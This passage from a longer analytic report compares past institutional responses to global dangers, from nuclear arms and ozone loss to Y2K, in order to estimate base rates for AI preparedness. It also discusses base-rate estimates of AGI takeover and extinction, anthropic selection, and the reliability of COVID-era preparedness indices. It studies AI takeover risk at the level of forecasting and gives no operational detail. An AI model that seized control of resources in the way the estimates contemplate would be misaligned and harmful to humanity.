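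One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, with a report of 2,200 incoming missiles. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), revised after the release of more documents, dates it to June 1980.

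The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that some other malfunction might cause another false alert, and that people would have to catch it. People caught the next ones. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, refused to pass on a warning of five missiles because he thought a real attack would involve many more. In 1995, as Kimball also recounts, a Norwegian weather rocket led President Yeltsin to activate Russia's nuclear command system. The first known American alarm of this kind was in 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. Over the 35 years from then to 1995, the two governments became better at handling false alarms but kept having them.

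Governments made more progress when they took on narrower problems. Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1955, and radioactive fallout turned up in American wheat and milk in 1959. The main obstacle was inspection, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors checking for underground tests would spy. The Cuban missile crisis convinced John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev that they had come dangerously close to war, and in July 1963 their negotiators reached a deal in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They did so by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections. The two countries kept testing underground for decades, and France and China, which hadn't signed, kept testing in the air. In 1996 governments agreed on a ban covering all tests, but the US Senate later rejected it.

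The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, took nine years from Ireland's proposal in 1959 to the first signatures in 1968. In the mid-1960s, US intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build a bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) counts only five that did so after the treaty, and South Africa later gave up its bombs.

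Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* calls efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons "enormously successful" and notes that 191 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scholars disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Some think many more countries would have the bomb without it, while the political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders' concerns about their political survival at home may have mattered more. Even before the treaty was signed, a State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally develop most of what it needed for a bomb and then withdraw. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

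The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept the number of nuclear powers to nine so far, but the system around it is weakening. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counted about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, more than 2,000 of them on high alert. The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired that February. In May, Non-Proliferation Treaty members ended a review conference without agreeing on a final document for the third time in a row.

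### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but governments didn't agree on worldwide limits until they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The first version of the protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out.

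A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and rich countries later helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Sinick thought policy-makers might have solved this global problem surprisingly quickly, though he noted that people disagree about whether they acted promptly enough.

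The treaty has worked. The World Meteorological Organization found that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, and its head expects the ozone layer to recover fully within decades (王, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). The US agency NOAA (2026) measured a greater ozone loss in 2026 but attributed it to the weather and judged that the long-term recovery was still on track. But some of the gases that replaced CFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce those too.

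### Recombinant DNA and biological weapons

Biologists acted much faster on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to pause some experiments because it feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made such rules a condition of its funding.

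The scientists at Asilomar acted without a disaster to prompt them. Berg's group could reach most of the people who mattered, because the field was small and mostly academic. The scientists also had a selfish reason to agree, since they wanted to avoid rules written by outsiders. Even so, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, opposed the agreement. The danger turned out to be much smaller than many had feared, and the government soon relaxed the rules. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can organise a quick response, but not whether their rules would have contained a serious danger.

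Agreements were much less useful against governments that wanted biological weapons. Countries banned the use of these weapons in 1925, but Japan used them against China in the 1930s and 1940s. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned making or keeping them as well, but it included no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Talks on adding inspections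 to the convention collapsed in 2001.

The nuclear test ban held up better than the ban on biological weapons, largely because countries could detect explosions in the air from far away. A secret weapons laboratory is harder to detect because it can look much like a vaccine plant from the outside. A forecaster who counted treaties in 1975 would still have recorded biological weapons as a success.

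### The financial crisis and the year-2000 bug

Ten years before the 2008 crisis, Brooksley Born, who headed a US financial regulator, proposed examining the largely unregulated market in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. Senior economic officials opposed her, and in 2000 Congress barred the agency from regulating most of these contracts. Blinder lists derivatives as one of several causes of the crisis, along with inflated house prices, heavy borrowing, reckless mortgage lending, unreliable credit ratings and pay that rewarded big gambles.

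Sinick saw two failures that could recur with AI. Powerful people were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, and some risks were no agency's responsibility, so everyone could leave them to others. But governments were better at limiting the damage than at preventing it. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the world avoided a second Great Depression. This is evidence that governments can respond to a crisis, but it is less reassuring for an AI disaster that moves faster than a bank run or that money can't reverse.

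The year-2000 bug came from programmers storing years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about it in print in 1971, but most organisations left the repairs until the second half of the 1990s. The work took a few years and by some estimates cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and only minor failures followed. Some countries that had done much less also had few problems, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary.

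The research group AI Impacts judged in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) that the Y2K bug was easy to fix even for people who started late. Every organisation knew the deadline, could test its own computers by changing the date, and would suffer directly if it did nothing.

### What the successes had in common

The table splits nuclear weapons into four problems, because institutions handled them so differently.

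| Danger | Early warning | Main response | Years between | Costly failure or scare first? | Was it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms race | 1944, Bohr | Baruch Plan, by the US government | 2 | Yes, two cities destroyed | No |
| Nuclear tests | 1955, start of talks | Partial ban, by three governments | 8 | Yes, fallout and the missile crisis | Partly |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1959, Ireland | Non-Proliferation Treaty, by over 50 governments at first | 9 | No disaster, but China's 1964 test alarmed others | Mostly, so far |
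| False nuclear alarms | 1960, Greenland radar | Repairs and human checks, by armed forces | Never finished | Yes, repeated close calls | No war so far, but alarms continued |
| Ozone loss | 1974, two chemists | Montreal Protocol, by governments | 13 | Yes, the ozone hole | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974, Berg's group | Asilomar rules, by scientists | 1 | No | Probably, but the danger was small |
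| Biological weapons | 1925, ban on use | 1972 convention, by governments | 47 | Yes, Japanese attacks | No |
| Financial crisis | 1998, Born | Rescue and new laws, by governments | 10 | Yes, the crisis itself | Not to prevent it, but it limited the damage |
| Year-2000 bug | 1971, Bemer | Repairs, by companies and governments | Over 20 | No | Yes, but it was easy to fix |

Faster responses did not always work better. The United States offered the Baruch Plan within two years of Bohr's warnings and it failed, while the ozone treaty took 13 years and worked. People sometimes acted before a disaster, but the two responses that came without even a scare dealt with problems that proved small or easy. Rival governments usually needed a scare before they would restrain themselves, and sometimes a scare wasn't enough.

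The ozone treaty had four advantages: few companies made the chemicals, cheap substitutes became available, people could see the harm, and the main producers could profit from the solution. None of these guarantees success. In 1946, only two countries had serious prospects of building large nuclear arsenals, and the harm at Hiroshima was obvious, but both countries still raced to build them.

Aligned incentives are the factor that best fits the outcomes. Biologists wanted to avoid outside regulation, and companies wanted their own computers to work in January 2000. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. By contrast, bankers earned large bonuses for taking the risks that led to the 2008 crisis, and Stalin wanted a bomb more than an agreement.

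This explanation is partly hindsight, since it's easy to say that incentives were aligned once people have cooperated. The table's nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of four features that often occur together, especially since four of the cases involve many of the same governments. The comparison is more useful for suggesting what to look for in AI than for estimating how much each feature matters.

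### How far AI shares these advantages

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, just as only a few made most CFCs. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that companies around the world work on AI, and that entering the field is easier than building a nuclear bomb was. A finished AI model is also software, so it is much easier to copy than a chemical plant. Rules for a few leading companies might therefore delay the spread of dangerous systems without stopping it.

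A cheap substitute for dangerous AI would be safe AI that is just as useful and costs about the same. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and Soares gave 90%. Carlsmith's estimate leaves a fair chance that AI developers could switch to safer systems, as chemical companies switched to safer gases. If Soares is right, each developer would have to give up a large advantage and trust its rivals to do the same.

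Visible harm is less likely to come early with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe think AI accidents are harder to understand in advance than a nuclear explosion, because the case for the danger rests on theory and can sound far-fetched. They add that the world may have to regulate AI before anyone sees something as horrifying as Hiroshima. Soares doubted that a smaller AI disaster would come first and change governments' minds.

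The incentives are mixed because nobody benefits if AI kills everyone, but many people expect to benefit from having the best AI before that happens. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can strike back after any attack, while AI's military value has no obvious limit. AI is also already valuable to business, whereas few people in the 1940s knew what nuclear energy would be worth. More hopefully, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and have less directly opposed interests. That looks less hopeful now, since SIPRI reported in 2026 that some nuclear-armed states lack direct communication and are less open about their weapons.

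Countries would also need to check that others were keeping an agreement. Satellites and sensors can detect missile sites and nuclear tests, and Zaidi and Dafoe think governments can control nuclear materials with relatively little disruption to industry. AI is harder to inspect because the same computers can manage a hospital's records or train a dangerous model. Inspectors could find the big data centres needed to train the largest models, but that would help less if better methods let people train dangerous models on far fewer chips.

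Overall, AI looks more like the nuclear arms race or biological weapons than like ozone loss. This comparison could be wrong, mainly if safe AI turns out to be cheap.

### Acting a decade or more in advance

Most of the responses in the table came after the danger had arrived. Some people working on AI are attempting the harder task of solving a problem decades early, with little help from other scientists and few chances to test whether the solution works. AI Impacts spent 10 to 20 hours looking for similar efforts in the past.

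Its benchmark was the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. In 1939 he began asking other physicists to withhold results that could help Germany build a bomb. Some refused at first, but Enrico Fermi reluctantly held back measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that their graphite wouldn't work.

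AI Impacts collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven features. The number of years in advance counted for 45% of the total score and the lack of feedback for 23%. The other five features were the severity of the threat, its novelty, the lack of support from scientists, the complexity of the prediction, and how specific the solution was to that threat.

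Szilard scored 7.24, the 20 leads averaged 5.6, and none of them was clearly as prescient as he was. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that misuse of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria came closest, at 7.11, followed by a project to develop encryption that quantum computers can't break, at 6.80. The year-2000 bug scored 5.76, and Asilomar, a second case included for comparison, scored 5.70. Some other cases scored low because people were reacting to a problem they already had. For example, the hotline between Washington and Moscow scored 3.90.

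The scores are very rough. For more than half of the cases, the top of the plausible range was higher than Szilard's score, so a longer study might find a case that matches his, but it might also lower some scores. For example, AI Impacts credits Fleming with warning about penicillin-resistant bacteria more than 20 years before anyone documented them, but researchers had reported resistant staphylococci by 1942. Fleming was still early to warn the public, but scientists could already see the problem in the laboratory.

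A shortage of examples doesn't prove that people can't prepare for dangers in advance. They may have tried and failed, or they may seldom have tried. AI Impacts therefore wanted to find failed attempts, which would show what goes wrong. Its search was also likely to miss quiet successes, since few people remember disasters that were prevented.

The survey's most useful result may be that even people who seemed to have only one chance usually got some feedback they could learn from. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could plan their mountain defences by watching other countries' wars. AI Impacts offered two explanations. Feedback may be common enough that AI developers will get it too, as Christiano expected when he predicted that they would practise on gradually harder problems. Or AI may be a rare exception, which is the view of people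 who think society will get only one chance to control it.

If Christiano is right, the ozone treaty and the year-2000 repairs are useful precedents, because in both cases people could measure the problem and check whether their solution worked. If AI is an exception, society would have to do something for which AI Impacts found no clear precedent other than Szilard.

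## From past cases to a base rate

Counting how often institutions responded adequately to earlier dangers gives a base rate for preparedness. The raw share of successes is misleading when there are few cases, because one success in one case would imply that institutions never fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids this:

P(success in the next case) = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

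The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p are equally likely before any evidence. After s successes in n cases, the probability density of p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average value of p is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

### Counting adequate responses

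This count leaves out false nuclear alarms, one of the nine dangers in the last section's table, because armed forces never finished dealing with them. Counted generously, five of the responses to the other eight were adequate: the limits on nuclear tests, the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone treaty, the recombinant DNA rules and the year-2000 repairs. Laplace's rule then gives (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or a 60% chance that the next response will be adequate.

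A stricter judge would count two of the five successes as failures. The test ban left countries free to test underground, and the danger from recombinant DNA was too small to show whether the rules would have worked. On the same facts, that leaves three successes in eight and a chance of 4/10, or 40%.

Eight cases are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Under the generous count, there is a 90% probability that the underlying rate is between about 35% and 83%. That range is too narrow, because the rule treats the cases as independent, and the three nuclear ones aren't.

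False alarms are hard to classify because it depends on what "adequate" means. None has led to war, so judging by outcomes adds one success to the generous count and gives 64%, but the result is 55% if they count as a failure because adequate preparation shouldn't rely on luck.

A forecaster could instead use only the two cases that most resemble AI, the nuclear arms race and biological weapons. The responses to both failed, so the rule gives a 25% chance of success. These cases fit better, but with only two of them, the rule's two imaginary cases influence the estimate as much as the real ones do.

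Counting past cases can't justify near-certainty when there are so few. Under Laplace's rule, a forecaster would need a record of 98 failures and no successes to be 99% sure that the next response will fail, since (98 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.99. Under another common version of the rule, which adds half a success and half a failure, the forecaster would need 49 failures. The actual record includes three successes on the strict count, so Laplace's rule would require 395 failures. Anyone who is 99% sure that society will be unprepared for AI must be relying on further arguments about what makes AI different.

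### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

If each of the 81 years since the atomic bombings of 1945 counts as a case, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, that someone will use a nuclear weapon in war in the next year. Over the next ten years the chance is about 11%.

The yearly chance could easily be higher than 1.2%. A common shortcut for a 95% upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of years, which gives 3.7% (the exact figure is 3.6%). If the yearly chance had been that high all along, the world would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use.

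The estimate depends on the starting date too. Including 1945 adds a year in which a country used nuclear weapons, which doubles the estimate to 2/84, or 2.4%. The rule also assumes that the chance was the same in 1962 as in 1995, which few historians would accept.

### Whether survivors see too clean a record

The online essay *we live in the luckiest timeline* argues that survival teaches us almost nothing about how well governments handle dangers that could kill everyone. If the Cuban missile crisis had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back on it, so people can only ever observe that the world survived, however reckless its leaders were.

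Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put a similar idea into mathematical form, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humans survive it. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In their example, the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P), and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have the catastrophe, and people survive in 50 of those. That leaves 550 worlds with people, of which only 50, or 9%, have had the catastrophe. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no inhabited world would have one on record. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about such events.

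One remedy is to use evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the dates when planets formed to estimate an upper limit on how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. Nobody has similar evidence from other planets about nuclear war.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no remedy is needed. The 5.5 figure describes what survivors would see if the true chance were 50%, but a forecaster knows the record and wants to find the chance. Long survival is evidence that the chance is low, since dangerous worlds seldom last. Thomas shows that this cancels out the distortion, so the observed rate is still a fair guide when the record is long.

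Suppose half of all worlds have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in each period, the other half have a 9% chance, and people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A world that still has people after ten periods is about 170 times as likely to be one of the calmer ones. If its people then find exactly one eruption in their past, the ratio falls to about 40, because survivors in a dangerous world are about four times as likely to find that record. Someone who saw one head in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads either 50% or 9% of the time would get the same ratio.

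Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's eruptions and would have existed whatever happened there. She has the same evidence as a person on Earth, so she should reach the same estimate. In the discussion under a post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, readers found that the original effect still holds if people reason as if they could only have been someone living at the same stage of a civilisation's history. One reader called that "kind of a wild" assumption, though Scott Alexander thought it might be no stranger than others in this field.

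Thomas has the better argument, but the dispute matters little for nuclear war, which would probably leave many survivors. If people had a 90% chance of surviving, the 5.5 in the original formula would fall to about 1.06. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who also doubts that selection has distorted the historical record much, though he notes that only a handful of papers have studied it. Selection matters even less for the eight responses counted above, because failures such as the financial crisis left almost everyone alive to record them.

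### What near misses add

A clean record can still mislead because of ordinary luck, and near misses help correct for that. Survivors can count near misses, so a forecaster can multiply how often they happen by the chance that each one ends in disaster. The Chatham House study lists 13 near uses of nuclear weapons from 1962 to 2014, or about one every four years. With the same illustrative 5% chance of disaster each time, the yearly chance of nuclear use would be about 1.25%, close to the figure from Laplace's rule.

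The result depends heavily on that 5%. According to *nuclear war anthropics*, podcast host Julia Galef told Ord in 2021 that she would have put the chance at maybe 25% for many of the near misses. She noticed that this "starts to add up", which made her doubt her estimates. She was right to doubt them, because at 25% each, the chance of getting through all 13 would be only 2.4%, and the yearly chance of nuclear use would be about 6%, well above the upper bound of 3.7%.

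Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a near miss. The *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject mentions 32 officially recognised "Broken Arrows", the Pentagon's term for the worst accidents with American nuclear weapons. Many of these accidents involved lost bombs that couldn't have started a war. And any count made before the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 told their story would have left out one of the most dangerous moments of the Cuban missile crisis.

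Near misses are better evidence about preparedness than about the exact chance of war, because the way an alarm was stopped shows whether the safeguards worked. They worked if the alarm stopped because two independent systems disagreed, but failed if it stopped because one officer ignored his instructions, even though the outcome was the same.

### Base rates for AI takeover and extinction

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the most thorough attempt to find base rates for AI. He estimated the chance that superhuman AGI will cause human extinction, and what share of the resources otherwise available to humans it will control. These are estimates of catastrophe rather than preparedness. He used six reference classes, and the table shows his weighted averages for the first 50 years.

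| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a far more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other alleged threats to human survival | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Governments and companies, compared with individuals | not estimated | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | not estimated |

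Some of these figures only loosely match what he wanted to measure. The 14% is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, and the 2.3% comes from recalls of cars, drugs and meat. The 30% is a forecast of how much of the economy AI could automate. It must contain a mistake, because it is presented as an average but is lower than every estimate that went into it.

The figure for inventions comes from a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half a success and half a failure to the observed counts. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that people could reasonably have feared would cause extinction, and in one count he sorted them into categories. His formula implies there were nine. None caused extinction, so the chance that the next one will is 0.5/10, or 5%. Laplace's own rule, which adds one success and one failure, would give 1/11, or 9%. Changing the assumption made before looking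 at any evidence nearly doubles the estimate, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

He gave the most weight to cases in which a species met a more capable one. About half of all large land animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction for humanity. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knew the other seven caused no extinctions. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

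Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For AI's share of resources, the range was 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. He concluded that worrying about AI doesn't require speculation, but that most of the classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. He expected the chance of existential catastrophe to fall between the two sets of figures, because humanity could permanently lose power without dying out.

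Freitas-Groff called the study rough and non-academic, and he didn't want people to treat its results as conclusive. He was especially sceptical of the extinction figure based on AI systems so far. It extrapolates from at most a few dozen deadly incidents to an event that kills eight billion people, and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data. The range of results is probably more useful than any of the averages, since it shows how much the results depend on choices the data don't determine.

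### Whether any reference class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such exercises can't produce a usable number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer can predict car accidents from data on similar drivers, and using a different dataset might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is so unlike anything in the past that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

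The second is deduction from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never says less than 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the log scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier rule.

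Those numbers are so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor gave the two forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the log rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. A large tournament on rare events could reveal the exaggeration. But success at forecasting floods and coups might not carry over to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records are still reasonable.

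Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is political legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning companies from openly releasing AI models, owes them an explanation they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts, but they want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

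Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* came out before their essay and takes a more favourable view of such numbers. He points out that people already know most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low starting probability that AI will. But AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so a forecaster can't treat it as a typical technology. Alexander thinks a number is clearer than "unlikely", which could mean 5% to one person and 25% to another.

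The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. He defends numbers as a way to state an opinion, while they deny that such an opinion can justify a costly law. Both could be right, since a minister could ask advisers for their probabilities to see where they disagree, and still refuse to ban anything until the advisers explained their reasons.

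Their objection is also weaker for preparedness than for extinction, because no species has lost control of a superintelligence it built, but governments have often faced unfamiliar dangers that required cooperation. Those cases are closer to the political events for which forecasters have useful reference classes. The count of eight responses is weak evidence, but it covers relevant cases.

### Reference class tennis

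People who disagree about AI can each choose the reference class that supports their view. An optimist might point to past technologies, none of which caused human extinction, and a pessimist might reply by citing the animals that died out after humans arrived. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis". Critics say it becomes the same clash of intuitions that reference classes were supposed to replace.

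Freitas-Groff thinks the problem is real but doesn't make the method useless, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of results suggests a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows what each side has to believe. In his study, people who get a high probability of extinction do so mainly by relying on what humans did to other animals, so they have to explain why AI is more like humans than like the other great apes.

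Reference classes owe much of their prestige to research on what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, while ignoring the details of the project itself. This often works better than a detailed plan. But the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), complained that people now use the term for almost anything. His examples include extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The name makes the other methods seem more reliable than the research on reference classes justifies.

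Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the term and name the method they are using. One reviewer thought this went too far, since people can misuse a good concept, and suggested asking what someone means by it. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his advice.

Kokotajlo still likes reference classes, but he distinguishes them from analogies, which rely on fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, the eight responses to earlier dangers are closer to analogies than to a reference class, as is the comparison between AI and a new species. When someone told him that people must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen it arrive, he thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

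### How far argument has to move the starting point

Even a weak base rate can show how strong the other arguments need to be. Freitas-Groff suggests expressing each later argument as an odds ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Starting from each of the three estimates of preparedness, the table shows how strong the combined evidence would have to be to reach a given level of confidence that society will be unprepared.

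| Record used | Starting chance of being unprepared | To reach 90% | To reach 99% | To reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 8 | 40% | 14 to 1 | 149 to 1 | 66 to 1 against |
| 3 successes in 8 | 60% | 6 to 1 | 66 to 1 | 149 to 1 against |
| 0 successes in 2 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 33 to 1 | 297 to 1 against |

The starting point matters a lot to someone who has one good argument rather than overwhelming evidence. Evidence that is nine times more likely if society is unprepared than if it is prepared would raise the three starting points to 86%, 93% and 96%, all below 99%.

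Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose someone uses only the arms race and biological weapons as past cases because AI, like them, involves rivals who don't trust each other. That choice raises the starting chance of being unprepared from 40% or 60% to 75%. Citing the same rivalry as a reason to go higher would count it twice. To go higher, they need evidence about AI that isn't already reflected in the choice of cases, such as whether any government could order a shutdown today.

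## What preparedness audits and indices can predict

An auditor can check today whether a government has the legal power to shut down a dangerous AI system. Forecasters need to know how well such checks predict the way the government would cope in a crisis. No AI crisis has tested an audit of this kind, but COVID-19 tested a detailed audit of epidemic preparedness within months of its publication.

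### The Global Health Security Index

The audit was the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security nonprofit, published with its partners in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country using only public information, according to NTI's *inaugural global health security index finds no country prepared epidemics or pandemics*. Five of the index's six categories cover how well a country can prevent outbreaks, detect them, respond quickly, treat the sick and comply with international norms. The sixth, the risk environment, covers wider conditions such as how effective the government is and whether the infrastructure is adequate.

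The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index, followed by the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. But the average score was just over 40, and even the 60 richest countries averaged only 51.9, as CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported. NTI concluded that no country was fully prepared, and COVID-19 soon bore this out. Because that conclusion applied to every country, though, it doesn't show whether the scores predict how well a country will do. They do so only if countries with higher scores do better than countries with lower ones.

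At first, countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index tended to report more COVID-19 deaths per million people. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between scores and deaths, on a scale from −1 to 1. A good preparedness index should have a negative correlation with deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment that the World Health Organization (WHO) organises, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37.

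Part of the problem was the death counts. A country with good laboratories finds and reports more of its COVID-19 deaths, and it probably has more old people, who were much more likely to die. Ledesma et al. (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths in the 300 days after a country's first case. Correcting for missing data changed this to 7% fewer deaths, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10% fewer. None of the three estimates ruled out zero effect, and only the last came close.

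The date of the comparison mattered too. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. One possible reason is that the virus reached well-connected countries first, before their preparations could make much difference.

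### Where the larger studies disagree

The best-known test is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, which studied 177 countries up to September 2021. The study first estimated what each country's infection rate would have been with average seasons, altitude, income and population density. It adjusted the death rate among infected people in a similar way, for age, obesity, smoking and other risks. It then compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures that governments can influence.

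Neither the index nor any of its categories predicted infections or deaths per infection. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Trust was a better predictor of infection rates. If the link were causal, and people in every country had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections. The same calculation for trust in government gave 13%. But trust didn't predict what share of infected people died, and Bollyky and colleagues warned that their study couldn't establish causes. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less corruption and inequality, which might explain part of the link.

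Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a result more favourable to the index, using data from 183 countries. They measured excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which don't depend on doctors diagnosing COVID-19. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. This adjustment changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths from 0.11 to −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths after accounting for age. The link remained when they held income constant.

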